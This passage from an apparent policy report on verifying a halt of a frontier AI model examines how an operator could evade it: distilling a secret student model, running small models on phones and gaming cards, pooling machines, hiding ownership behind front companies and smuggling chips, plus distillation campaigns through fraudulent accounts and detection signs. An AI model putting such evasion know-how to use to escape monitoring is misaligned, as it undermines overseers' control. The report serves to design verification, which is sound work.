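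The gap is larger on difficult questions. The Qwen3 model gets 29% of the science questions wrong, nearly twice GPT-5's 15%, whereas on MMLU-Pro it makes about one and a half times as many errors as GPT-5. Tests like these may understate the loss of factual knowledge because they concentrate on textbook subjects. A 4 GB model has much less room for obscure facts, such as the parts list of a particular radar. A searchable document collection would help if the operator already had the right documents.

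DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B shows most clearly what distillation itself adds. It started as a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. After training on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, it scored 15 points higher on both GPQA Diamond and the Intelligence Index, but only 4 points higher on MMLU-Pro. It apparently learned R1's way of working through problems more readily than R1's knowledge. However, this pattern isn't uniform, as the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 10 points on MMLU-Pro.

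Mathematics and coding are relatively easy to teach to a small model, because a program can often check the answer. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, a developer can train the small model on a stronger model's code and actions, then improve it further through reinforcement learning with automated tests. This works best for self-contained problems. In a large software project, the model must also keep track of many files and recognize when its plan has failed.

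Long agent tasks are harder because errors accumulate. For example, if a large model makes a fatal mistake on 0.5% of steps and a small one on 1%, the large model finishes 61% of 100-step tasks and the small one 37%. For 500-step tasks, the rates are 8% and less than 1%. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, but a weaker model is presumably worse at that too. None of Epoch's four measures isolates long agent tasks, so the 6-to-12-month estimate may not apply to them.

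### Why benchmarks flatter small models

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Michael Kratsios, the presidential science adviser, made a similar criticism of distilled models in a memo described by ASIS International. He wrote that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. He was defending American companies against competitors, but the criticism applies to any student model trained mainly on questions that resemble the test.

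*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release in January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 was a full-sized model, and the smaller models trained on its outputs would have been even less useful.

Cloutier and colleagues think more highly of two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. They consider both capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that have made Anthropic so much money. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

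That estimate covers open models of any size, many of which need a server, so it doesn't show that models small enough for a gaming card are only four months behind. But the gap affects how much an operator gains by cheating. If a partial halt covers only the operator's newest model and permits open-weight ones, the operator can lawfully run a substitute that may be only a few months behind, and has little reason to distill a secret student for everyday work. If the halt covers every model above a certain level of ability, the operator has no lawful substitute, so a secret student is worth more.

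### The cost of training a student

Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. A student model with 70 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 70 billion × 1 trillion, or about 4 × 10²³ operations, which is between the monitoring and ban levels in the MIRI draft. Running at 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100s would finish in about 12 days. Renting them at $2 to $3 per chip-hour would cost roughly $600,000 to $900,000.

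That estimate covers only the student. The teacher also has to process or generate every token, which takes about 2 operations per parameter. For our operator's model, one trillion tokens would take 2 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly five times as much as training the student. The two together would occupy 1,000 H100s for about ten weeks. The true figure could be much lower, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. It could also be higher, because chips often run well below 40% utilization when a model is generating text.

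Cost figures for student models often leave out the cost of the teacher's answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation. A verifier judging whether an operator could afford to train a secret student should check whether the teacher's answers already exist.

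An operator can also avoid most of the computation by starting with an existing small model. For example, our operator's teacher could generate 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens in total, in just under two days on 1,000 H100s. A 70-billion-parameter student could learn from them in another nine hours. Some successful projects have used far less data. A group including Stanford University started with Qwen2.5 32B and trained it on about 1,000 worked solutions to make s1-32B. The new model scored 60% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for the original in Epoch AI's tables.

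### Before or after the halt

Before the halt, distillation is legal and ordinary. The operator's 100,000 declared chips could run the teacher and train the student in about 17 hours. That is 0.2% of their yearly capacity, so compute accounting would have to be extraordinarily accurate to reveal an unreported run. After training, the student is a 35 GB file, and the verifier has no activity to detect until someone runs it.

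Training a student from scratch after the halt requires a large secret run. The run would occupy our operator's hidden remnant of 1,000 chips for about ten weeks, during which the chips couldn't serve users. Training is also harder than inference to split among small sites. But adapting an existing model takes only two or three days, so a verifier is unlikely to catch it in progress.

The better time to guard against this is therefore before the halt takes effect. An agreement could require the operator to list every model it has trained in the past year, state which ones learned from the halted model, and deposit a digital fingerprint of each, which is a short code computed from the model's file that changes if any of the weights change. If an inspector later found an unlisted model, the operator would have to explain where it came from. The list wouldn't expose a student that the operator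 had omitted and never ran at a monitored site, but it would stop the operator from passing off a new student as an old, permitted model.

The agreement also has to define what it halts. If it names one file of weights, it could miss a quantized copy, which is technically a different file, and a student, which is a different model. The ban should cover any version of the halted model and any model trained on its answers after an agreed date. Companies distill their models so often that a ban without a date could catch thousands of harmless products.

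Proving that a student model was trained from a particular teacher may be difficult. A student can pick up its teacher's favorite phrases and characteristic mistakes, but other models also pick these up from AI-written text on the internet. Similar behavior would justify asking for training records, though it wouldn't prove a violation by itself.

### Distillation through customer accounts

The best public evidence about distillation comes from companies that accuse rivals of distilling their models without permission. In these cases, the student's developer opens accounts with the company that owns the teacher, sends large numbers of questions and trains the student on the answers.

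In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and described "new, obfuscated methods" of evading OpenAI's defenses, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI attributed these methods to DeepSeek employees. Mahmood said in written testimony to the same committee that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

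On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic told two US senators in June that accounts linked to Alibaba had conducted another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

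Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Mediafax's *Hackerii lasă AI-ul să lucreze în locul lor. Avertismentul Anthropic*, the report attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at almost three million a day. The report counts just over 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

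In the June figures, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which could be a busy programmer's usage. In the September figures, the average was about 470. A limit on each account's usage might therefore catch one campaign and miss another. The difference doesn't prove that Alibaba changed its methods, because the periods overlap and Anthropic may have counted accounts differently.

Anthropic describes several signs that exposed the earlier campaigns:

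- accounts that shared payment methods and sent questions in coordinated patterns
- tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow ability
- technical data attached to requests, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff
- a shift of nearly half of MiniMax's traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release

The joint advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory also lists continuous use without the idle periods normal for people as a sign.

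Distillation doesn't always involve repetitive prompts, however. Mediafax reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. These prompts look natural because ordinary people wrote them. Anthropic also found a reseller that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

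All of these accusations come from companies with a commercial interest in them or from a government that wants to protect those companies. The joint advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the list, but not the inclusion of GPT-5. The advisory is better evidence of how the agencies think distillation works than of which models were used to train which others.

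Nobody knows exactly how much the students gained. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading US companies' advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead of Chinese companies, and that distillation lets the Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months. The estimate relies on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments. It suggests that text alone can transfer much of a model's ability, but it doesn't show how small the student can be.

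Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers. Anthropic claims early evidence shows that this cuts the data distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see the actions a coding model takes, such as editing a file or running a test, and can train on those. Providers may also secretly send suspected distillers to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security, which would give them worse outputs to train on.

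None of these defenses would stop our operator from distilling its own model, because it can see the model's full reasoning and holds the only usage logs. The outside evidence is useful in two other situations. Customers may already have distilled the halted model, so switching it off would leave their student models running. Or the operator may try to replace its lost service by distilling a foreign model that is still available. In both situations another company has account records, so a halt agreement should provide a way for AI companies to share evidence of large distillation campaigns with the verifier.

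### Which work a small substitute could take over

An intelligence service that uses AI to translate intercepted messages, summarize documents or sort reports by topic could probably manage with a smaller model trained to imitate the original. These tasks are short, and staff can check a sample of the results. The same is true of customer support and routine office writing. The smaller model would make more mistakes, but it could process far more text per chip.

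Programmers would notice a greater loss. The smaller model could complete a function, explain an error or write tests, but programmers would have to supervise it more closely on a large project. Giving it several attempts would help when a program can check the result. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

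A student is least suitable for work that only the newest models can do, such as running a research project for days, finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software or proving a difficult theorem. A laboratory that cheats so that its best model can help develop the next one would lose much of the benefit if it used a student instead. If the halt was a response to one of these abilities, a false halt that relies on a student is less dangerous. But the 6-to-12-month lag means that today's small models can already do some things that only the largest could do a year or so ago, so the verifier can't assume a student is harmless because it is small.

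The operator could use both models, sending easy questions to the student and difficult ones to the original. If the student took 90% of the remnant's 6,200 conversations, the original would need only 7 copies on 112 chips. The student would need another 56 to 349 chips, depending on how much memory each conversation used. The whole service would fit on roughly 170 to 460 chips instead of 1,000, and users with difficult questions would still get the original's answers. These figures are also illustrative.

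At 460 kW or less, such a site would be hard to find except through the sales records for its chips. An 8-billion-parameter student model doesn't even need data-center chips, because it can run on computers people already own.

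## Running small models on phones and personal computers

People can run a small enough model on phones and computers they already own. The operator then needs no data center, AI chips or new electricity supply, and no central server handles users' questions. Of the seven things a hidden service needs, that leaves mainly the weights and the users. The weights become the verifier's best evidence, because each user's device needs its own copy. On the other routes they are the hardest part to trace, because the operator can keep every copy inside buildings it controls.

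### What phones and computers can run

To write one token, a device has to read from memory every weight that the model uses for that token. This sets a ceiling on its speed in a single conversation:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) reports that Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card can read up to 1.8 TB per second from its memory. A 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 15 GB, so if the model uses all its weights for each token, the card can write at most 120 tokens per second. A phone's memory is much slower. But people read only about 4.8 tokens per second, according to a study cited in *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), so a device can be much slower than the card and still write as fast as its owner reads.

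*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which takes up less than 1 GB at 4 bits, on four devices. Each device generated the same long essay 20 times in a row, with one second between runs. The figures for the desktop card come from *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026).

| Device | Parameters | Sustained speed (tokens per second) | Main limit in the test |
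|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 with an AI accelerator | 1.5 billion | 6.9 | Memory speed |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 1.5 billion | 10.4 | Heat |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 1.5 billion | 23.7 | Heat |
| Laptop with an RTX 4050 | 1.5 billion | 132 | Battery |
| Desktop with an RTX 4060 Ti | 4 billion | 81 | No overheating |
| Desktop with an RTX 4060 Ti | 7 billion | 57 | No overheating |

In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, the iPhone began at 40 tokens per second but slowed sharply by the third essay. The Samsung slowed less but took a minute and a half to process each prompt before writing. They attribute this to the software and the settings they had chosen to prevent overheating. They tested only one unit of each device. Phones have no fans, and Zou and colleagues give 42°C as the limit for a comfortable back cover. Some published speeds overstate what a phone can sustain because the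 testers let it cool between runs. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), for example, describes breaks of 200 seconds.

Generating twenty essays of about 600 words each used 5% of the iPhone's battery, so a full charge would be enough for about 400. The laptop lost 12% in about five and a half minutes, so a full charge would last roughly 45 minutes. Tummalapalli and colleagues estimate two to three hours for a typical laptop, which is hard to reconcile with their own measurements. Battery life doesn't limit either device while it is plugged in.

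Phones can run somewhat larger models. Tummalapalli and colleagues cite an earlier result of 10 to 20 tokens per second for a 4-billion-parameter model on the Samsung's processor. Zou and colleagues cite 11.68 tokens per second for a 47-billion-parameter model on a phone. Even at 4 bits per parameter, that model needs about 24 GB, twice the Samsung's memory, so the phone presumably kept much of it in storage and read only the parts it needed.

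A model of this size can do more than its size suggests. In Epoch AI's tables, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, released in August 2025, answers 61% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about the same eleven months earlier, and GPT-4 scored 31% in June 2023. Hunyuan's score probably overstates its ability, as with other small models. Models that do well on such tests also tend to write out long reasoning before they answer. At 10 tokens per second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning takes more than three minutes.

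Knoop and Holtmann tested models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on three gaming cards and concluded that the cards could replace cloud services for most small-business work. The main exception was fast answers about long documents, which needed the most expensive card. Ordinary shops sell that card for about $2,000, while an H100 costs more than $25,000. It can also serve many people at once, because one pass through the model's weights can produce a token for each of them. Knoop and Holtmann's tests went up to 256 simultaneous requests, so one desktop computer could serve a whole department.

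### How many devices would match the remnant

Our operator's 1% remnant handles about 6,200 conversations at once. If each receives one 1,000-word answer a minute, the remnant writes about 138,000 tokens per second. That rate is an assumption, so the comparison is illustrative, but the device speeds are measurements. Matching it would take:

- 13,300 Galaxy S24 Ultras running the 1.5-billion-parameter model
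- 5,800 iPhones running the same model
- 1,050 laptops running the same model
- 2,400 desktops running the 7-billion-parameter model

A large ministry may already own that many devices. They would have to run continuously, and the iPhones would need charging about every four hours, but a personal assistant only has to run when its owner asks it something. The users also pay for the electricity, which cost at most 4 cents per million tokens in Knoop and Holtmann's tests.

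The total is a fair comparison for work that divides into small, easy pieces, such as translating thousands of short messages. It is badly misleading for hard problems, because each phone runs a model with less than a six-hundredth of the original's parameters, and adding phones only adds attempts. Suppose the original solves a problem half the time and the phone model solves it once in 10,000 tries. If 5,800 phones each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44%, close to the original's 50%. But somebody then has to find the right answer among 5,800, which is close to hopeless unless a program can check them.

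Working memory doesn't combine across phones either. Tummalapalli and colleagues limited each device to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words for the question and answer together. The model can handle 16 times as much, given enough memory, but 5,800 phones with the 2,048-token limit still can't read one 50-page report as a whole. A verifier who converted a country's phones into H100-equivalents and added them to the operator's hidden capacity would greatly overestimate what the operator could do.

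### Pooling machines to run a larger model

Volunteers have tried to get around the size limit by splitting one large model among many computers. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) describes the best-known system, Petals. Each computer stores a few of the model's layers, does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the next computer. For models with more than 50 billion parameters, this can be faster than having one computer repeatedly load layers from its main memory or disk.

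The Petals network ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that needs more than 350 GB of memory. It generated about one token per second, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026). At that speed, a 1,000-word answer would take about 22 minutes. *SwarmHarness* (2026) reports that the network peaked at over 800 active machines. By comparison, more than 5 million computers have contributed to BOINC, a volunteer platform for scientific calculations. Most of those calculations divide into separate jobs, but a language model has to finish each token before starting the next.

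Our operator's model would probably run at a similar speed. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 500 GB, so with some working memory it would need about 20 RTX 5090s, which have 32 GB each. If each card and its internet link took 50 milliseconds, a token would take one second to pass through all 20. These figures are illustrative. The cards could process several conversations at once, but each conversation would still get only one token per second.

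Newer systems have improved on Petals without removing the delay between machines. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) chooses which layers each computer stores, then sends each request along the best available chain of computers. On real volunteers' machines, it was consistently faster than earlier decentralized systems. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) still treats slow connections as a central problem. It examines a common way to speed up inference, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Over the internet, the drafts added so much traffic that they made the service slower, so the system discards unlikely drafts before sending them.

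A pool like this could handle overnight jobs for a few patient users, but it is a poor way to hide a halted model. An open network has to let strangers join, and one of them could be the verifier. A private pool of the operator's own staff avoids that problem, but 20 gaming cards in one room would be faster and simpler to run. The cards would cost about $40,000 and have a total of 640 GB of accelerator memory, half of MIRI's proposed limit. An agreement that counts only data-center chips would miss them, so registration rules should cover gaming cards once an owner has more than a few in one place.

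### Copies that nobody can recall

Suppose the operator gives an 8-billion-parameter student model, stored as a 4 GB file, to 5,000 officials. Any of them could leak a copy, lose it or take it abroad. If each had a 0.1% chance of exposing a copy in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all 5,000 kept the model secret that year would be less than 1%. With 200 officials, it would be 82%. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that this route can stay secret only if the group is small.

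A verifier who obtains a copy can examine it without the operator's permission. A fingerprint that matches the halted model or a listed student identifies the file, but it doesn't show when anyone last ran it, since the file may have been on the device since before the halt. Updates are stronger evidence because software makers usually sign them with a digital key that only they hold. A signed model whose answers include events after the halt almost certainly came from the operator and must have been made since then.

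Nobody can reliably recall the copies of a model already on phones and personal computers. An operator can tell connected devices to delete the model, but the command won't reach a phone that is switched off or a file that someone has copied to another drive. Some people will still be running the model even after an honest halt, so finding one of them doesn't prove that the halt was false. An agreement should therefore define what the operator has to do about these copies. It could require the operator to stop distributing and updating the model, send a deletion command and report how many devices confirm it. The verifier could then subtract the confirmed deletions from the number of copies distributed to get a rough count of the devices still to account for. This count isn't possible if the operator published the weights before the halt.

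Anyone holding the device can easily recognize the app, because it takes up gigabytes of storage, works offline, and drains the battery faster. Zou and colleagues found that polishing text on a phone took at least 1.38 times as much power as sending it to the cloud. App stores and update servers also keep records of accounts and downloads. A public app would expose a false halt almost at once.

A state that gives the model only to its own officials or soldiers leaves fewer traces. It can install the model before handing out the devices, so it needs no public app or customer accounts, and users may face prison if they talk. The verifier could still get evidence from purchase records, the people who prepare the devices, and the devices themselves. Armies lose equipment, and a force that loses 1% of its 10,000 tablets a year loses 100. If the weights on a lost tablet are encrypted, though, whoever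 finds it may learn very little.

### Why verification proposals leave out consumer devices

Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis and leave open whether these could be used to break an agreement. Their confidence in monitoring chips at declared sites depends partly on that exclusion, because older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security features. They also expect that as hardware improves and training needs less bandwidth, consumer graphics cards and scattered machines will be able to supply the same computing power.

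Baker and colleagues set their lower limit at thousands of high-end chips because checking smaller uses would require more precise methods and could mean intruding on people's own computers. They see some benefit in leaving small-scale computing alone, since this limits government overreach. But they concede that advanced AI may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous.

Baker and colleagues think only two of their six layers of verification, chip security features and network monitoring, might work for small deployments. These could keep a model's weights encrypted so that only monitored chips can read them, which would stop the halted model from reaching a laptop. The encryption has to be in place before any copy leaves, and it wouldn't stop a student model that the operator had trained earlier. They expect little from whistleblowers and interviews at this scale because so few people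 need to be involved. That is true of a small team with one server, but less so of a model on 5,000 officials' laptops, since every user knows about it.

Military devices are even harder to verify. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's AI governance program, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data-center computing after about five years of serious effort. They rate verification for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after those five years. They also expect "severe political challenges" to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields. An army would probably refuse to let a rival inspect even a soldier's translation tablet because, as with weapons, the inspector might learn the army's other secrets.

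This gap is serious if a halt is meant to stop a particular use of AI. Small models may be good enough for routine intelligence work or propaganda, and Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Limits on data centers would barely affect an operator who needs only small models. The agreement would have to ban the use itself, and the verifier would have to look for its effects and for people willing to report it.

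If the halt responds to something only the largest models can do, such as breaking into well-defended systems, it is reasonable to exempt consumer devices at first. A phone can't run those models, and a pool of gaming cards runs them too slowly to be much use. Inspecting private phones would also lose the agreement a lot of public support and add very little security.

That argument weakens the longer the halt lasts. Epoch AI estimates that models running on a single gaming card trail the best available models by 6 to 12 months, but this assumes that both keep improving. If a halt froze the largest models while work on small ones continued, models running on a gaming card might match the halted ones on standard tests within about a year. Small models might well improve more slowly without new large models to learn from, but negotiators should still plan for them to catch up. Every six months,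 the verifier could test the best models that run on a current gaming card for the abilities that prompted the halt. If the results come close to those of the halted models, negotiators could reopen the exemption for consumer hardware.

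## Hiding ownership behind front companies

Unless the operator runs a small model on devices that people already own, someone has to buy chips, rent computing power or occupy a building. A front company can do any of these for the operator. Some fronts are shell companies, which have no business of their own, while others do real work as cover.

### What a front hides

A front company can hold the title to a data center, order chips, sign a rental contract or open the accounts that the operator's staff use to access the model. All of these may be in plain view. Neighbors can see the data center and the utility can bill it for electricity without knowing that the operator controls it.

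A verifier uses satellite images, power records and tips to find a secret building, but it needs company filings, bank records and people who know about the arrangement to connect a known building to the operator.

How much a front company helps depends on whom the agreement binds. If a halt applies only to our operator, a company, then a front could run 10,000 H100-equivalents in a data center with proper permits and a few genuine customers, and nothing about the site would appear to break the agreement. If a treaty instead requires every owner of a large cluster to register it and accept monitoring, the front has to register too, and hiding the real owner helps the operator much less.

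Front companies are also a cheap way to evade any rule based on the total number of chips one owner has. Assuming each company costs $1,000 a year, a separate front for each of the 625 small sites described earlier would cost $625,000 a year, less than 2% of the roughly $40 million a year needed to run the sites.

### Lawful secrecy in data-center building

A verifier can't treat every data center with an unknown owner as suspicious, because there are too many of them. NBC News reviewed more than 30 data-center proposals in 14 US states and found confidentiality agreements and apparent shell companies in most of them.

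Developers have an ordinary commercial reason to hide their identity when buying land. A data-center manager at Visa, quoted by Bisnow, a property news service, said that the price of land rises "exponentially" once the seller knows who is buying. Local officials often go along with the secrecy. In one town where residents objected to a project by the developer Applied Digital, the head of the local development agency told NPR (*Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, 2026) that the company had required the nondisclosure agreements and that they were legal. Louisiana's economic development secretary confirmed to Type Investigations (2026) that Meta made everyone involved in negotiating its Hyperion data center there sign the company's own confidentiality agreement.

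Wisconsin Watch found that officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, helped hide a $1 billion, 520-acre Meta project for more than a year.

Corporate filings can link a front company to its owner, as they did for a data center project in Piqua, Ohio. The city had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, J5 LLC, that barred officials from naming J5's owner. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced J5 to Meta through an annual filing by J5's Nevada branch. The filing listed a building at Meta's headquarters as the company's address and David Kling as its manager. A 2021 Facebook securities filing listed Kling as deputy general counsel. Meta didn't respond to Hunterbrook's request for comment.

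Hunterbrook then looked for related companies. The same person had signed J5's registrations in Ohio and Nevada, and a public database listed her as an officer of 78 companies. Six had links to data centers. Four of these were already confirmed as Meta fronts, and the other two were J5 and a company called Hatchbo, whose owner remains unconfirmed. Her signature alone is weak evidence, much weaker than the headquarters address, because she works for a firm that incorporates companies for many clients.

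Meta was presumably trying to keep its name out of the news, and it had no treaty inspectors to fear. An operator faking a halt would be more careful about the address on a form. Even a careful front can't easily hide from everyone, because officials, the utility and the builders need someone to deal with. A confidentiality agreement keeps these people from telling the public, but a halt agreement could require an exception that lets them talk to the verifier. Some local governments have already limited such secrecy. According to the AI Now Institute, Pima County, Arizona, now requires full disclosure for 90 days before a public body votes on a project.

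### Chip smuggling through intermediaries

The best evidence on how front companies buy AI chips comes from US prosecutions for smuggling to China. Since October 2022, US law has required a license to send advanced chips there, and smugglers have bought them through intermediaries posing as permitted customers. An operator trying to get chips after a halt began would face a similar problem.

| Intermediary | Alleged scale | Period | How it came apart |
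|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | October 2024 to May 2025 | A detained shipment, a tip and an undercover agent |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s exported, two further shipments stopped | September 2023 to November 2025 | Law enforcement stopped the later shipments |
| "Company-1", Southeast Asia | About $2.5 billion of servers bought | 2024 to 2025 | Compliance holds, inspections and camera footage |

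Hao Global is the best established of these cases because the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court documents. Hsu agreed to buy about 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo, which says he deceived it about the customers. The first order went through, but in February 2025 agents of the US export control agency, BIS, detained part of the second in Atlanta. The group switched to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In May the agents learned of pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, sent in an undercover officer and took the chips. The smugglers, thinking the chips had been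 stolen, wired a $1 million ransom to an account the government controlled. Two other men charged in connection with the case have pleaded not guilty.

Janford Realtor was a much smaller front with a poorer cover story. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that, despite its name, it never took part in a property transaction. Janford and its partners received $3.89 million from China and sent 400 A100s there through Malaysia and Thailand. One of its owners tried to rename it "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

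In the third and far larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker with selling servers to China through a company identified in the indictment as Company-1. Supermicro isn't a defendant and says the men deceived it too. Company-1 became one of Supermicro's 15 largest customers, according to Fortune (2026). The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that $510 million of servers went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

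Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious and, as orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that the defendants got around these checks with inside help, including a "friendly" auditor and false leases for data-center space. Inspectors also saw thousands of dummy servers that stood in for machines already in China. Surveillance cameras filmed the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, preparing some of them before a Commerce Department inspection.

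The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) says the plea agreement is dated 12 November and requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the manager remains at large.

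An inspection can therefore fail even when inspectors get into the right building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends checking that servers work, examining their labels for tampering and confirming the identity of everyone who accompanies the inspectors. A verifier could also compare a company's purchases with the space and power it has. Company-1 allegedly needed false leases because it was buying more servers than it could house.

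Enforcing a halt would require faster investigations than these. The Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges. In another California case, the owner of Earthmade Computer allegedly smuggled more than $300 million of servers in 2023 and 2024. He was arrested in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on using phone networks to combat chip trafficking, notes that investigators typically reconstruct such diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. Of the three cases in the table, only Hao Global is known to have lost a shipment within six months of starting.

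### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The figure covers only chips moved into the country, not capacity that Chinese companies openly rent abroad.

Epoch made two estimates of chip smuggling into China and combined them. For the first, it added up the amounts in public allegations, reduced the total to account for errors and for chips that may never have reached China, then divided by the share of smuggling it thought had become public. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each might sell, then allowed for chips that bypass those sellers. The median was 530,000 for the first estimate and 700,000 for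 the second.

The first calculation depends heavily on two cases. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which Company-1 accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under US investigation, for 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the 136,000 Nvidia chips it reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips, and Epoch's model allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China.

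The share of smuggling that comes to light is even harder to know. Epoch's median guess is 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range from 10% to 80%. The top of that range implies a total one-eighth as large as the bottom. (A footnote in the same report gives the upper end as 60%.)

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That is reasonably close to Epoch's median of 169,000 for the same year. But Epoch borrowed much of its model of black-market sellers from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

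Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 180,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $18,000 each, the average price implied by Epoch's figures for Company-1. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, since countries often record the same trade differently. Still, a verifier can use such gaps to look for diverted chips without knowing the names of any front companies.

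The known cases are fronts that were caught, so we can learn more from them about the mistakes that expose smugglers than about how likely a typical front is to stay hidden. But they show that fronts can operate at the scale a false halt would need. Company-1 allegedly bought more computing power than our operator's entire declared capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch counts 1,776 H100s from the Hao Global case as having reached China, enough for 111 copies of the operator's model.

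The operator's position differs from a smuggler's in two ways. A smuggler has to find buyers, so reporters can discover the trade by posing as customers or talking to sellers, while the operator would be buying for itself. But the operator would have to keep using and repairing the chips for as long as the halt lasted, whereas a smuggler's work ends with delivery.

### Biopreparat

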